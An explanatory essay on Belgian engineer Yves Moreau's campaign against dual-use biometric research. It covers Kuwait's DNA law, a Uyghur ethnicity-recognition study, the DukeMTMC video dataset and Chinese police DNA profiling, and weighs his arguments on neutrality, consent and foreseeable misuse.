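# Yves Moreau on surveillance and dual-use machine learning research

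## Who Yves Moreau is and what he argues

Yves Moreau is a Belgian professor of engineering at KU Leuven who builds machine learning methods for human genetics. Since 2015 he has also campaigned against mass surveillance. He focuses on studies of faces, video and DNA that researchers publish in ordinary journals and that police forces can then use for surveillance. By his count, journals have withdrawn 40 articles after his complaints. In 2023 the Einstein Foundation in Berlin gave him its individual award for promoting quality in research.

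In his day job, Moreau leads a group that looks for genetic variants that cause disease. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, and any two people share roughly 99.9% of them. Most of the differences are harmless, but a few cause severe disease. To find these, the group compares the DNA of people who have a disease with the DNA of people who do not. It also develops algorithms for drug discovery. Moreau contributed to DECIPHER, a rare-disease database. In *Fireside Chat with Professor Yves Moreau*, Corpas (2025) recalls that DECIPHER shaped how researchers share genetic data across borders.

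This work led him to privacy, because families seeking a diagnosis wanted their data shared as widely as possible and he began to ask who would control it. His technical answer is federated analysis, in which the data stay where they are and the calculation is sent to them. Moreau (2026) gives an example in *Taking a Bigger Byte*, a statement to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. Several hospitals want the average weight of all their patients. Each counts its patients, adds up their weights and sends only those two numbers to a central node, so no individual weight leaves a hospital. The node then divides the total weight by the total number of patients. He acknowledges that the protection weakens with many variables or complex models, because statistical attacks can then recover some of the data.

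He also teaches a short ethics module to engineering students.

### From Kuwait to Xinjiang

For most of his career, Moreau was happy in what he calls a "protected bubble" of hard mathematical problems. That changed in 2015, when a colleague sent him a news story about Kuwait's plan for a DNA database of everyone in the country, including travellers there for a few days, according to *Yves Moreau*, the Einstein Foundation's profile accompanying his award. The plan looked to Moreau like surveillance for its own sake.

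Kuwait's parliament had passed the law on 1 July 2015, days after a suicide bomber killed 27 people at the Imam Sadiq Mosque. Human Rights Watch, in *Kuwait* (2015), quoted one member, Jamal al-Omar, as ready to approve "anything needed to boost security measures". Anyone who refused to give a sample risked a year in prison and a fine of 10,000 dinars, about $33,000. DNA also reveals family relationships, and Scientific American reported in *Kuwait Law Mandating DNA Tests for All Residents Fuels Discontent* that some residents feared challenges to their citizenship.

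The Constitutional Court struck the law down on 5 October 2017, some 27 months after the vote, on petitions from Kuwaiti citizens. The foundation's profile incorrectly has parliament scrapping it "within months". In July 2016 the UN Human Rights Committee had found that the law restricted privacy unnecessarily and disproportionately. The emir told the authorities that year to amend it, but parliament had still not acted in January 2017, as Human Rights Watch noted in *Kuwait* (2017). Al-Hamoud (2017), who covered the ruling for the *Arab Times*, lists four articles that the judges found unconstitutional: those that set up the database, forbade refusal, fixed the penalties and applied the law to everyone. The judges could not separate the remaining articles from these four, so they struck down the whole law. The ruling was final, according to a second *Kuwait* release from Human Rights Watch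 (2017).

Moreau had worked with Kuwaiti lawyers and other academics to draw attention to the plan, and he describes them as "part of a successful effort". That description seems fair, since it is hard to say how much the foreign academics added to the efforts of the lawyers, the UN committee and the emir. The victory was also limited, since Kuwait's official entry procedures now include biometric registration. According to Alkarama, a human rights group, the Interior Ministry invoked that requirement in a recent dispute over a citizen's departure.

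Moreau next focused on Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most of the country's Uyghurs live. He read a BBC report that passport applicants there had to supply fingerprints, a 3D face scan, a voice recording and blood for DNA analysis. He contacted Human Rights Watch, whose staff were already investigating but lacked the technical background to judge what the police were buying. From 2017 he provided that expertise, and together they documented a plan for a DNA database of most of the region's population. He later turned to facial recognition.

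### The terms

Biometric data are measurements of the body, such as faces, fingerprints, gait or DNA, that can identify a person. Facial recognition software matches a face in an image to a known person. Ethnicity recognition software assigns a face to an ethnic group, and can do so without identifying the person. Person re-identification finds the same person in footage from different cameras, usually by body and clothing. Forensic DNA profiling reads a small set of DNA markers, far less than a genome, to identify a person or their relatives for the police or the courts.

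Research on people or their identifiable data is human-subjects research. It normally needs ethical review and informed consent, which means free agreement to take part, given with knowledge of the purpose and risks. Moreau told Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022) that all biometric research is human-subjects research, and that people in computing tend to miss this because they see only pictures on a screen. One reason is that they often start from a benchmark dataset, a shared collection of data for training and comparing methods, and never meet anyone in it. DukeMTMC, for example, consists of video from an American campus. When a published paper has a possible problem, the publisher can attach a notice called an expression of concern. A retraction formally withdraws the paper, which usually stays visible but is marked as retracted.

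### The argument against neutrality

Engineers often respond to worries about misuse by saying that technology is neutral. In *Introduction*, Spiekermann describes one such engineer, Antonio, whom she considers typical. Antonio knows someone might misuse what he builds, and he cares, but he thinks the abuser is responsible for any abuse and finds the possibility a nuisance to dwell on.

Moreau accepts that the same invention can heal and harm. In *About Me*, he calls technology "morally ambiguous" and takes as his epigraph a passage from Francis Bacon on Daedalus, the engineer of Greek myth, who devised the labyrinth and also showed people how to use the thread that leads out of it. But he denies that this ambiguity frees the inventor of responsibility, because research gives people new abilities, and these change the world no matter who later uses them.

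Dual-use research can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Commenting on a European project that involves an Israeli start-up, Moreau said that the technology could be useful for self-driving cars but also for military drones. Because so much research is dual-use, the label alone is not enough to condemn a study. Moreau's argument rests on the narrower claim that for some research the harmful user is already evident. His main example is a published study on recognising Uyghur faces. Several Chinese suppliers were already advertising products that could tag people in video by ethnicity, Uyghurs in particular, while the authorities were sending hundreds of thousands of people in Xinjiang to camps. "The dangers are quite obvious," he told the Internet Health Report.

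Once a use is that foreseeable, good intentions are no longer a full defence. This standard is ordinary outside research. Heather Zeiger, who interviewed Moreau for Mind Matters News' *Dual-Use Technology and Research Ethics* (2024), compares selling DNA sequencers with selling laboratory chemicals, where suppliers ask buyers who they are and why they want the chemicals, and flag unusual orders. A supplier who ignores the flag is at fault even if they wish no one harm. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) also moves away from intent, but emphasises responsibility shared by many people in the research system.

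From this, Moreau concludes that scientists have a duty to act. They understand what their tools can do before the public does, and he thinks this gives them a moral authority that they almost never use. "We have a special right to talk about it," he says. Moreau reports that telling people geneticists never meant their technology for this has had an impact. Scientists' understanding is much easier to accept as a reason to speak up than as a source of authority, which is the weakest step in his argument because knowing how a classifier works does not make anyone a good judge of policing.

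Moreau likes to compare computing with older fields. He argues that physicists have reflected on the nuclear bomb, chemists on chemical weapons, and doctors on the horrible things they can do to people, while computer scientists have no such habit. He calls himself a "concerned scientist", which recalls the scientists who warned of nuclear war after 1945. The comparison works well for professional culture but less well for controlling the technology. Physicists did most of their public reflecting after Hiroshima, and governments could still restrict access to uranium then. Nobody can restrict a published algorithm in the same way, which is if anything a reason for computer scientists to reflect earlier.

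The comparison implies a charge of moral disengagement, in which people detach their moral standards from what they do at work, and "technology is neutral" helps them do it. Moreau puts it more mildly, saying that tech research has become "more disengaged from social issues". In the Einstein Foundation's March 2024 podcast *AI and ethics*, he describes a community guided by naive stories in which technology always turns out well, and whose researchers resent ethics paperwork because they don't intend to do anything wrong.

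### Free inquiry, replacement and prediction

The obvious objection to Moreau's argument is that it restricts free inquiry, which he calls one of his own core values. He answers that free inquiry cannot mean scientists doing whatever they want, especially in biometrics, where he thinks the threats are now huge. If biometric research is human-subjects research, it already requires consent and ethical review, so asking for them is uncontroversial. But he also demands that researchers stop "unethical biometrics research", and his main examples are facial recognition and forensic population genetics. This could mean only studies that lack valid consent or serve a persecuting police force, or it could mean much of both fields. Impact Ethics warns that people use "dual use" as an accusation, which produces silence, and as a shortcut to broad restrictions that nobody has analysed. That warning does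 not undermine the narrower demand, but the broader one would need much more argument.

Moreau answers another common objection, that someone else would do the work anyway, by pointing to people who changed an outcome by refusing. Jack Poulson, who later wrote with him to the publisher of the Uyghur study, quit Google over Dragonfly, a project for a censored search engine in China. Others followed, and Google dropped the project. Moreau's second case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, from which Google withdrew after its staff protested. Both cases are good evidence that a few people can change what a company does, but weaker evidence that they can stop the work elsewhere, since the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

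Moreau could give the following answer to the objection that someone else would do the work, though he does not. Replacing a researcher who refuses usually takes time and effort. A published method with its code and data saves the next team months of work, and publication in a respectable journal gives it credibility, so a refusal can make a harmful system harder to build even where it cannot prevent one. If the objection excused one researcher, it would also excuse every other, including the replacement. A refusal achieves more when the skill is scarcer. For a standard face classifier, which many groups can train, it may achieve very little, and the remaining reason to refuse is simply to avoid taking part oneself.

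Prediction is harder, and Moreau admits that large language models and image generators surprised him as much as anybody. In his 2026 statement he adds that it is still unclear which characteristics people will one day be able to predict from a genome. He offers the clinical trial as a model there, since doctors reduce the foreseen risks as far as they can and work hard to anticipate the rest. He does not apply this model to surveillance research, but applying it would naturally give researchers a duty that grows as the use of their work becomes clearer. Someone who improves image recognition in general can know little about how it will be used, while someone who trains software on faces with ethnic labels knows nearly everything that matters. A lot of computer vision falls between these cases, and for that work his argument offers questions to ask more than answers.

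### What he accepts

Moreau has worked with DNA databases for about twenty years and does not oppose them as such. Medical ones save lives, and he accepts that DNA helps the police to catch criminals. On the Einstein Foundation podcast, he described normal police work as collecting traces at crime scenes and comparing them with a database of a limited number of people, those whom the police consider most dangerous. He distinguishes this from a register of an entire population. He favours limits on equipment sales over a total ban. A company can cap the number of sequencers it sells to a police force at what normal police work usually requires, and refuse certain buyers altogether, such as the police in Xinjiang. When a society trades freedom for safety, he told Mind Matters News, the burden "when it really gets harsh, is on some smaller groups".

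Moreau weighs benefit against risk most explicitly in the April 2026 statement to the congressional commission, where he invokes double effect, a principle from moral philosophy. In its classic form, an act with both a good and a bad effect can be permissible if the agent intends only the good one, does not use the bad one as a means to it, and has a proportionate reason to accept it. Moreau relies mostly on the last condition. He writes that the goal should be to keep most of the benefit while reducing the harm to an acceptable level, as low as is practical, rather than to remove every risk if that also removes every benefit. He worries about red tape in particular, and writes of research, "We cannot afford to break it while trying to fix it." A drug company can add the cost of compliance to the price of its product, but a university scientist loses time, publishes less, and may give up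 on human data and switch to animals.

All of this concerns biomedical data. Moreau does not apply double effect to surveillance research, and in the same statement he treats the continued use of DukeMTMC as a clear breach of research ethics. A critic might ask why facial recognition should not get the same generous treatment, which he does not explain there. His remark about smaller groups is probably the best available answer. Unlike a volunteer in a medical study, who agrees to a risk for the sake of patients, a Uyghur who walks past a camera has not agreed to anything and gains nothing from it. His appeal to double effect is also consistent with his view of intent, because the classic principle requires more than a good intention.

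### AI in general

Moreau's remarks on AI in general are similar but less precise. In the abstract of his talk *Artificial Intelligence: Utopia or Brave New World?*, he asks, "Should we develop all the technologies we can develop?" He leaves the question open there but concludes from it that technologists need a deeper culture of responsibility. His position on surveillance implies that the answer is no, at least for some systems and some buyers. He gave another talk, *Are we all Oppenheimers?*, in Leuven in March 2025.

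His complaint about AI as a whole is mainly that it is being developed too fast. On the Einstein Foundation podcast he compared AI developers to half-drunk teenagers driving on a mountain road, and said they could reach the same place more safely by going a little slower. He thought OpenAI's release of ChatGPT "not particularly responsible" and blamed economic incentives. He approves of the European Union's data protection law and its AI Act, but doubts that rules achieve much among people who see them as a hurdle. He leaves open whether they will have a significant effect while companies race each other worldwide. He signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI development, and said a year later that, if he was being reasonable, he had known the pause was not going to happen.

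## How face and video research reaches surveillance systems

Moreau's argument from foreseeable use assumes that published research can reach the police. The usual route starts with researchers who photograph or film people and turn the images into a benchmark dataset. Other researchers use the dataset to develop a method, which they publish. A company then builds a product, and a police force buys it. The research is easy to document because it is published, and the police purchases are fairly easy to document because Chinese police forces publish tenders. Companies' work in between is mostly hidden, so the claim that a particular paper ended up in a particular product is usually an inference.

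### The study of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces

*Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2018), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, appeared in a Wiley journal on data mining. Four of the five authors worked in China, and the fifth, Wanquan Liu, worked at Curtin University in Australia. They photographed 100 Uyghur, 100 Tibetan and 100 Korean students at Dalian Minzu University, a Chinese university for ethnic minorities. The students were 18 to 22 years old and posed in good light. Coda Story, a news site that investigated the paper in 2019, reported that there were over 7,000 photographs.

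The team then looked for the parts of the face that best distinguish the three groups. The best was a T-shaped region that includes the eyes, nose and mouth, with an accuracy of 78%, according to *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* by IPVM, a trade publication that covers video surveillance. Guessing among three groups of equal size would be right about 33% of the time, so the software had clearly learned something. But the test was easy, because every student belonged to one of the three groups and none was Han, the majority in China. A street camera in an eastern Chinese city would have to pick out a few Uyghurs from a mostly Han crowd, often in poor light and at a bad angle, and the 78% accuracy is very weak evidence of how well the method would do that.

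The paper also found that these T-shaped regions were "not suitable for general face recognition", so the method helped tell which group a person belonged to, but not who the person was.

Other researchers were working on the same problem. Coda Story found a paper on telling Uyghur faces from Han faces, from a 2016 biometrics conference in Chengdu. In 2017 the IEEE, an American engineering association and large publisher, put out a paper from Xinjiang University on a face database with at least 800 Uyghur and Kazakh "volunteers".

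### What the police were asking for

Police interest in ethnicity recognition is older than the Wiley paper. IPVM discovered that three camera makers, Uniview, Dahua and Hikvision, helped write a 2017 Chinese standard for public surveillance systems that has a field for ethnicity (reported in Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu*). In evidence to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, Healy (2021) explained that the police camera standards only "recommended" ethnicity detection, but that a supplier of the standards advised treating it as mandatory. He also quoted a tender from Yulin, a city in southern China, for face recognition systems that had to support the attributes "Uyghur, Han", the same distinction the 2016 conference paper had worked on.

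Tenders show only what buyers want. The best evidence of actual use is a New York Times investigation from April 2019, which The China Project's *'Automated racism'* summarises. Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought the technology since 2018. In Sanmenxia, a city in central China, a system ran 500,000 checks in one month on whether residents were Uyghurs. Dahua denied selling an ethnicity function, but its systems sent "real-time Uyghur Warnings" to the police, according to Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police*. IPVM found similar offers from Huawei, Megvii and Hikvision, though it found no products for recognising Tibetans or Koreans.

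The demand seems to have lasted. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, used government and corporate records to map surveillance purchases in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and found that police bureaus were the main buyers and were acquiring AI-based biometric technology. The analysis covered 346,298 procurement records. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, list some of the official phrases used as search terms, including "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". The phrase is good evidence that someone in the system wanted such an alarm, but it does not show how many police forces bought one or whether it worked.

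None of this connects the Wiley paper to a product. Coda Story found no evidence in 2019 that Xinjiang's police or Chinese surveillance companies had directly applied its conclusions. The paper is also unlikely to have started anything, since the standard came out the year before. Companies that supply police camera networks probably had far more than 300 students' faces to train on. The paper may well have contributed almost nothing to Uyghur recognition in practice, so the case against it has to rest mainly on what its authors were trying to build and how they obtained the photographs.

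### Wiley's defence

In 2019, Moreau began pressing Wiley to retract the paper. That November, the publisher replied that "this article is about a specific technology, not any application of that technology". It added that companies had designed facial recognition mostly with white subjects and that research on other faces enriched the field. The journal's editor, Witold Pedrycz, had already said that people might use facial recognition for "unexpected malicious purposes", which the editors did not support.

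This version of the neutrality argument is reasonable for much research on faces. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that such algorithms often have harmless commercial uses, such as tagging people in photos on social media. Software trained mostly on white faces also tends to make more mistakes with other people's faces, and more varied training data can help.

But the defence fits this paper badly. More varied data would help software to recognise individual Uyghurs, Tibetans and Koreans, but the authors improved the sorting of people by ethnicity and had found the facial regions they used unsuitable for recognising individuals. They suggested that their work might help anthropologists study how facial features evolved, but they also wrote that face recognition had great potential in border control, customs and public security. By 2018 the police use was hardly "unexpected".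 Moreau said that his field had been "playing with fire in an arsenal" and asked IPVM whether anyone really needs models that track groups as vulnerable as Tibetans and Uyghurs.

### Consent, approval and the paper's status

Curtin University's investigation damaged the paper more than the argument about neutrality did. In an August 2021 letter, which Moreau passed to IPVM, the university found that Liu had breached the Australian research code by failing to get the students' informed consent and the required ethical approvals. It asked for the paper to be retracted and for Curtin's name to be removed. Liu refused to answer some of the allegations, fell ill during the investigation and resigned. By then he had become a professor at Sun Yat-sen University in China. Curtin also told Reuters that Liu should have sought ethics approval, as Needham reported.

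The authors had sent Wiley a consent form with no date or signature and an approval letter from Dalian Minzu University. The form described the research as non-commercial but did not mention its purpose, so a student who read it would not have learned that the researchers wanted to recognise ethnic groups. The letter was dated two months after the authors had submitted the paper, although ethics committees normally give approval before research starts. Better paperwork would not have settled whether a Uyghur student could have safely refused.

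The IEEE retracted a different study that used the same face database, citing the fact that the database had been deleted and that the authors did not respond when it asked about consent. Neither reason concerns the purpose of the research, and the authors could have answered both by keeping the database and producing signed consent forms.

Wiley has been more cautious. It issued an expression of concern in September 2020 and said in 2021 that it was reviewing Curtin's request for a retraction. The latest notice seems to be *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024), which the journal published that March after a third party sent it new information. According to the notice, the authors said they had collected the data in 2014, but images from the same dataset had apparently appeared in a 2010 paper, and another paper gave the collection date as 2012. One figure also seemed to duplicate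 one in another article, without permission or citation. The notice does not mention consent, Curtin's findings or the police. The paper does not appear to have been retracted.

The uncertain date also matters ethically. If the researchers took the photographs by 2010 or 2012, years before the mass detentions in Xinjiang, it would be unfair to expect them to have foreseen the camps. The authors and editors who published the results in August 2018 had much less excuse.

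### Why better accuracy would not help

Suppose police cameras screen 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are Uyghur. The software detects 90% of the Uyghurs and wrongly flags 5% of the other 999,000 people. That gives 900 correct alerts and 49,950 false ones, so under 2% of the alerts are correct.

Most of the alerts are false because Uyghurs are so rare in this population. If half of the million people were Uyghur, the same software would produce 450,000 correct alerts and 25,000 false ones, so about 95% would be correct. A system that is nearly useless in an eastern city could therefore work quite well in Xinjiang, where close to half the population is Uyghur.

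Engineers could also improve the software. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of non-Uyghurs, the first population would produce 999 false alerts, and almost half of all alerts would be correct. This would spare roughly 49,000 people from being mistaken for Uyghurs by the police. But Moreau objects mainly to the correct alerts, which draw police attention to people because of their ethnicity, without any suspicion of a crime. Perfect software would be worse by this standard, because it would send 1,000 of these alerts instead of 900. James Leibold, a scholar of ethnicity in China, similarly told Coda Story that such profiling violates the presumption of innocence.

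### DukeMTMC

Moreau's other main example involves no ethnic labels and begins in the United States. One day in March 2014, researchers at Duke University in North Carolina filmed students on their way between lectures. They used eight cameras for 85 minutes each and recorded about 2,000 people in more than 2 million frames. In 2016 they published the footage as DukeMTMC, a benchmark for software that follows several people across several cameras. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation paid for the work.

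Duke's ethics board had approved recording in a "defined indoor space" and sharing the data only on request, the university explained in The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces*. The researchers instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. One of them, Ergys Ristani, said that posters had warned passers-by and that nobody had asked to be left out, but people may not have seen the posters or understood what they were agreeing to. Duke took the website down on 25 April 2019. Carlo Tomasi, who had supervised Ristani, apologised and took full responsibility. He said that he had never worked on facial recognition and had wanted to study how objects move in video, "whether they are people, cars, fish or other".

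Harvey (2021), in *Duke MTMC Dataset*, found that Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk had used the dataset's footage in research papers. The New York Times had named all four companies as suppliers of facial recognition to Chinese police. Two Chinese military universities had also used the footage. Of the citations that Harvey's project had verified by 2019, 143 (47.8%) came from China and 57 from the United States.

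The same companies did the research and sold the surveillance systems, which is a closer link to the police than anything known about the Wiley paper. In 2018, for example, researchers from SenseTime and SenseNets ran "extensive experiments" on DukeMTMC to improve re-identification, which can be used to track suspects. It is reasonable to infer that some of what these companies learned went into their products. But no public document seems to show this for a specific product, and a Duke spokesman said the university had "no way of knowing" how people had used the data.

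American users included Microsoft, IBM and the Department of Homeland Security. Harvey says that Chinese companies used the dataset for technically the same reasons as everyone else. The difference lies in the customers, which makes it hard to judge a dataset without asking who will use it.

### Why the data kept circulating

Taking down the DukeMTMC website did little to stop research using the dataset. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) traced the use of DukeMTMC and two face datasets in nearly 1,000 papers. They sampled about a fifth of the papers that cited DukeMTMC or its derivatives and found 73 from 2020, a year after the dataset was withdrawn, that used the data.

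Most of this use went through derivatives, new datasets made from an old one. The most popular was DukeMTMC-ReID. Its makers used the boxes that the Duke team had drawn around each person to crop the video into pictures of individuals, which a computer can apparently do without human help. Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original dataset online, but two derivatives with its images were still available. Princeton University's CITP, a technology policy centre, counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC or a derivative, of which at least 116 used a derivative. It called the removal of the original dataset "only a cosmetic response to ethical concerns".

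Researchers could also have missed the reason for the withdrawal. The dataset's web address stopped working, and Tomasi's apology did not appear in any official channel for the dataset. Someone who downloaded a derivative in 2020 may not have known that anything was wrong. The licence was not much of an obstacle to police use either, since it prohibited commercial use and a police force is not a business. Peng and colleagues found no clear evidence of commercial use of DukeMTMC, but they looked mainly at published research, where such evidence would be scarce.

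Researchers have continued to use DukeMTMC, though ignorance is a weaker excuse now. Moreau is studying more than 3,000 articles from 2020 or later that refer to the dataset. In his April 2026 statement to the US-China commission, he estimated that about three quarters of them use the data, which would be at least 2,250 articles, and that over 80% involve researchers from China. He called the dataset "a major tool for the development of surveillance technology by Chinese researchers". These figures are preliminary. He promised a detailed report for after the summer, but it does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

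If the estimates are right, they show very widespread use of data that Duke had withdrawn for breaching its ethical approval. They are weaker evidence of surveillance, because an article that uses a benchmark may never lead to a product. The Chinese share also needs to be compared with China's share of all re-identification papers, because if Chinese researchers write most of those, they will also write most of the papers on any popular dataset in the field. The rise from Harvey's 47.8% may be partly due to a different counting method, since Moreau includes every article with at least one researcher from China.

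### Whether the data made tracking better

The strongest challenge to the claim that such datasets advanced surveillance comes from people who also want to get rid of them. *Questioning the Effectiveness of Person Re-Identification Datasets* (Wrobel, 2026) describes a University of Hamburg project in which the researcher Pranav A tested whether training on re-identification datasets helps software track pedestrians. Such software relies on an encoder, a model that turns each picture of a person into a list of numbers. If two lists are similar, the software labels the pictures as the same person.

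The project compared encoders trained on re-identification data with a general encoder trained on other images. The specialised training brought no improvement across eight model designs and three tracking benchmarks, and neither did combining five datasets into a larger one. The models had mostly learned the colour of people's clothes, which was much easier to recover from their embeddings than identity. Pairs of different people wearing the same colour produced three to five times as many false matches.

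*When Person Re-identification Meets Changing Clothes* (2020) gave an early warning of this. It pointed out that people in popular benchmarks, including DukeMTMC-ReID, hardly change their appearance, so a model can succeed by learning to recognise their clothes. The Duke team filmed on a single day, so people were almost bound to wear the same clothes throughout. A model that recognises a red jacket will score well on such data, but it will lose its target or follow a stranger once people dress differently.

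This weakens Moreau's description of DukeMTMC as a major tool. If training on such data does not improve tracking, thousands of papers may have contributed less to police systems than one would expect from their number. But it does not refute him, because the Hamburg project tested only what models learn from the datasets. A company can take a model design that researchers developed on DukeMTMC and retrain it on its own footage, where the same people appear on many days in different clothes. A benchmark also lets companies compare methods and gives young engineers practice. Nobody seems to have measured these indirect benefits, which could easily be larger than the direct benefit of training on the data.

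Wrobel concludes that researchers should not build these datasets, since no benefit remains to weigh against the missing consent. This is a good argument against collecting more such footage, but it is hard to combine with the claim that the same data are dangerous because they make surveillance work. Critics who use both arguments have to say which effect they mean. The consent objection avoids this problem, because the students at Duke had a right not to become research material whether or not the research was useful.

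## DNA profiling and consent under police power

Consent is a harder problem for DNA than for video, because a police officer may be in the room when someone gives the sample. DNA also reveals information about the donor's relatives, who have not consented.

### From a blood sample to a match

A forensic laboratory takes DNA from blood, saliva or a trace at a crime scene and reads it at around twenty places where a short sequence repeats. The number of repeats varies between people, and the list of these numbers is the person's profile. The police store profiles under people's names and compare each new crime-scene profile with all of them. If every number agrees, the trace probably came from the same person. If many but not all agree, it may have come from a close relative, since a child inherits one number at each place from each parent.

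A DNA match means little until someone estimates how many other people would also match. *Ethical Considerations for Forensic Genetic Frequency Databases* (D'Amato, Joly and colleagues, 2023), a report for the International Society for Forensic Genetics, explains how experts do this. Suppose 20% of the copies of one marker in a population have 12 repeats and 25% have 14. The chance that a person has one of each is 2 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.10, where the 2 accounts for either parent having supplied either copy. People inherit each marker independently of the others, so the expert can multiply the probabilities for all the markers. If the probability were 0.10 for each of ten markers, the full profile would occur in one person in 10 billion.

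Markers on the Y chromosome need a different method. A father passes them to his son as a block, mostly unchanged, so the expert has to count how often the whole block turns up in a reference collection. If 3 men in 30,000 have it, it occurs in about one man in 10,000. Brothers and cousins on the father's side often share a Y profile, which makes it worse at identifying an individual but very good at finding a family.

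Published population studies report how common each version of a DNA marker is in a particular group. Researchers typically sample a few hundred people, and many also submit their data to a reference database that contains no names. *Forensic characterization and genetic polymorphisms of 19 X-chromosomal STRs*, for example, added data from 206 Han people from Guizhou province to earlier data on 20 Chinese groups, partly to establish a Chinese reference database.

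### Whose DNA the police collect

Kuwait had wanted a sample from everyone, but the Chinese police need far fewer because they use Y-chromosome markers. From 2017 they drew up family trees of men with the same surname and took DNA from 5–10% of them, according to the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Police can then trace an unknown man's DNA to his family even if he never gave a sample. Each man in the database represents roughly ten to twenty men, so even a willing donor exposes many others.

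This campaign extended earlier ones in Tibet and Xinjiang to the whole country, according to *Genomic surveillance* (2020) by ASPI, an Australian think tank. Human Rights Watch reported that police in Xinjiang collected blood under the guise of a health programme, although the authorities have denied that the programme included DNA. *Mass DNA Collection in the Tibet Autonomous Region* (Dirks, 2022) estimated that between 919,282 and 1,206,962 samples had been collected in Tibet since June 2016, or a quarter to a third of the population. That is far fewer than the "nearly all residents" of Tibet and Xinjiang reported in The Intercept's *Journal Retracts Paper Based on DNA of Vulnerable Chinese Minorities* (2021). Human Rights Watch (2022) found that people in Tibet apparently could not refuse, and cited an official report of blood collection from kindergarten children in Lhasa. The authorities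 said they aimed to fight crime, find missing people and ensure social stability, according to the Munk School's *Mass DNA Collection in the Tibet Autonomous Region from 2016–2022*.

In his April 2026 statement, Moreau puts China's national database at over 150 million profiles and the American one at about 20 million. He extrapolated the Chinese figure, since he considers 100 million, from 2020, the last reliable one. According to The Strategist's *Genomic surveillance*, ASPI researchers thought in 2020 that the total might already be as high as 140 million, so his estimate is plausible. Relative to population, the two countries are much closer, with about 11 profiles per 100 people in China and 6 in the United States. The more important difference is that the Chinese police have sampled millions of people who were not suspected of any crime.

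### What the papers contribute

Moreau is concerned about what police gain from working on population studies. In Radio Free Asia's *Researcher concerned about ‘unethical’ Chinese police and Uyghur DNA research*, he says that the published information is not very dangerous in itself, but that police geneticists are often not highly trained and careless profiling makes a database unreliable. He says that when they publish with academics, they learn to do the work properly, can claim that their database is sound, and gain social status.

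The point about training is convincing, because the work is easy to get wrong. D'Amato and colleagues report that of 147 datasets researchers submitted to the reference database STRidER between July 2017 and July 2019, only 48 passed its quality check. But Moreau also calls the research "fundamental" to building the police databases, which is probably too strong. A computer can find a match without published frequencies, and a police force that rarely has to convince an independent court has less need to know how rare a profile is.

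Ancestry markers help to estimate which population an unknown person comes from, so developers need samples from many groups. Just Security's *Scientists are aiding apartheid in China* traces a set of 55 such markers that researchers had tested on over 8,000 people from 139 populations. The Uyghur samples came from Li Caixia of China's Ministry of Public Security. The American companies Thermo Fisher and Illumina then built the set into sequencers marketed to Chinese police. This is better evidence that research led to a product than anything known about the Uyghur face study, though Uyghurs were a small part of the worldwide sample and the companies could probably have sold the machines without the Uyghur samples.

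Moreau's other example is YHRD, a reference database of Y-chromosome profiles that forensic scientists use worldwide. He counts 350,000 profiles, of which 132,000 (38%) are from men in China, and says that its developers worked closely with Chinese public security. The Intercept reported that one study of nearly 38,000 men in China had 30 authors, at least nine of them affiliated with the police. The study has since been retracted. Moreau describes YHRD as based in Germany. According to Bartram in *Begehrte DNA*, its founders developed it at the Charité hospital in Berlin, but in March 2024 they announced a move to a server that the site's terms place in Chicago.

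The direct risk to the men in YHRD seems low. Users cannot download genetic data, and D'Amato and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that anyone could identify a person from an entry. In 2022 the curators also removed a function for inferring ancestry. This supports Moreau's view that publication itself does not cause the harm, but it does not show whether the men agreed to take part.

### What the numbers show

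In 2017, Moreau noticed that Thermo Fisher had supplied 40 DNA sequencers to Xinjiang, a region of about 25 million people. He told Mind Matters News that he would have expected one or two for each major city. The benchmark is his own, and the purchase is better evidence of the police's capacity than of how they used it. But the number fits a plan to profile most of the population much better than it fits ordinary crime-scene work.

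Moreau's best-known figure comes from a review of about 500 Chinese genetics papers, one in five of which involved Uyghurs. Uyghurs make up about 1% of China's population, so a proportional share would be five papers, but he found about 100. The South China Morning Post's *China’s genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns* separately reports on 529 forensic genetics papers from 2011 to 2018. Among those with police or justice-system involvement, 22% had data on Uyghurs and 17% on Tibetans, who make up about 0.5% of the population.

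Population share is a poor benchmark, however. The precision of a frequency estimate depends mainly on the number of people sampled, so a group of 10 million needs about as large a sample as a group of a billion. China recognises 56 ethnic groups, and a researcher who wanted good reference data on all of them would study minorities far out of proportion to their population. Geneticists also have a scientific reason to study Uyghurs, whose ancestors lived where eastern and western populations mixed. A fairer comparison would be with the Hui, Miao and Yi, who each number roughly 9 to 11 million. If Uyghurs appear in many more papers than these groups do, that would be good evidence of special attention, but Moreau's published figures do not include this comparison.

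Moreau told Radio Free Asia that "about half" of the papers had a co-author from the police, the judiciary or a body under their control. Mind Matters News gives the share as "most" of the papers he "identified", and a higher share is unsurprising if he picked these out as suspect. In Retraction Watch's *Study of China’s ethnic minorities retracted* (2020), he counts over 100 papers on Tibetans and Muslim minorities with at least one police co-author. He accepts that police forces often work with forensic geneticists, but objects to the scale. He says researchers often receive authorship in exchange for samples, so police officers probably took the blood in many of these studies, though a police co-author does not prove it.

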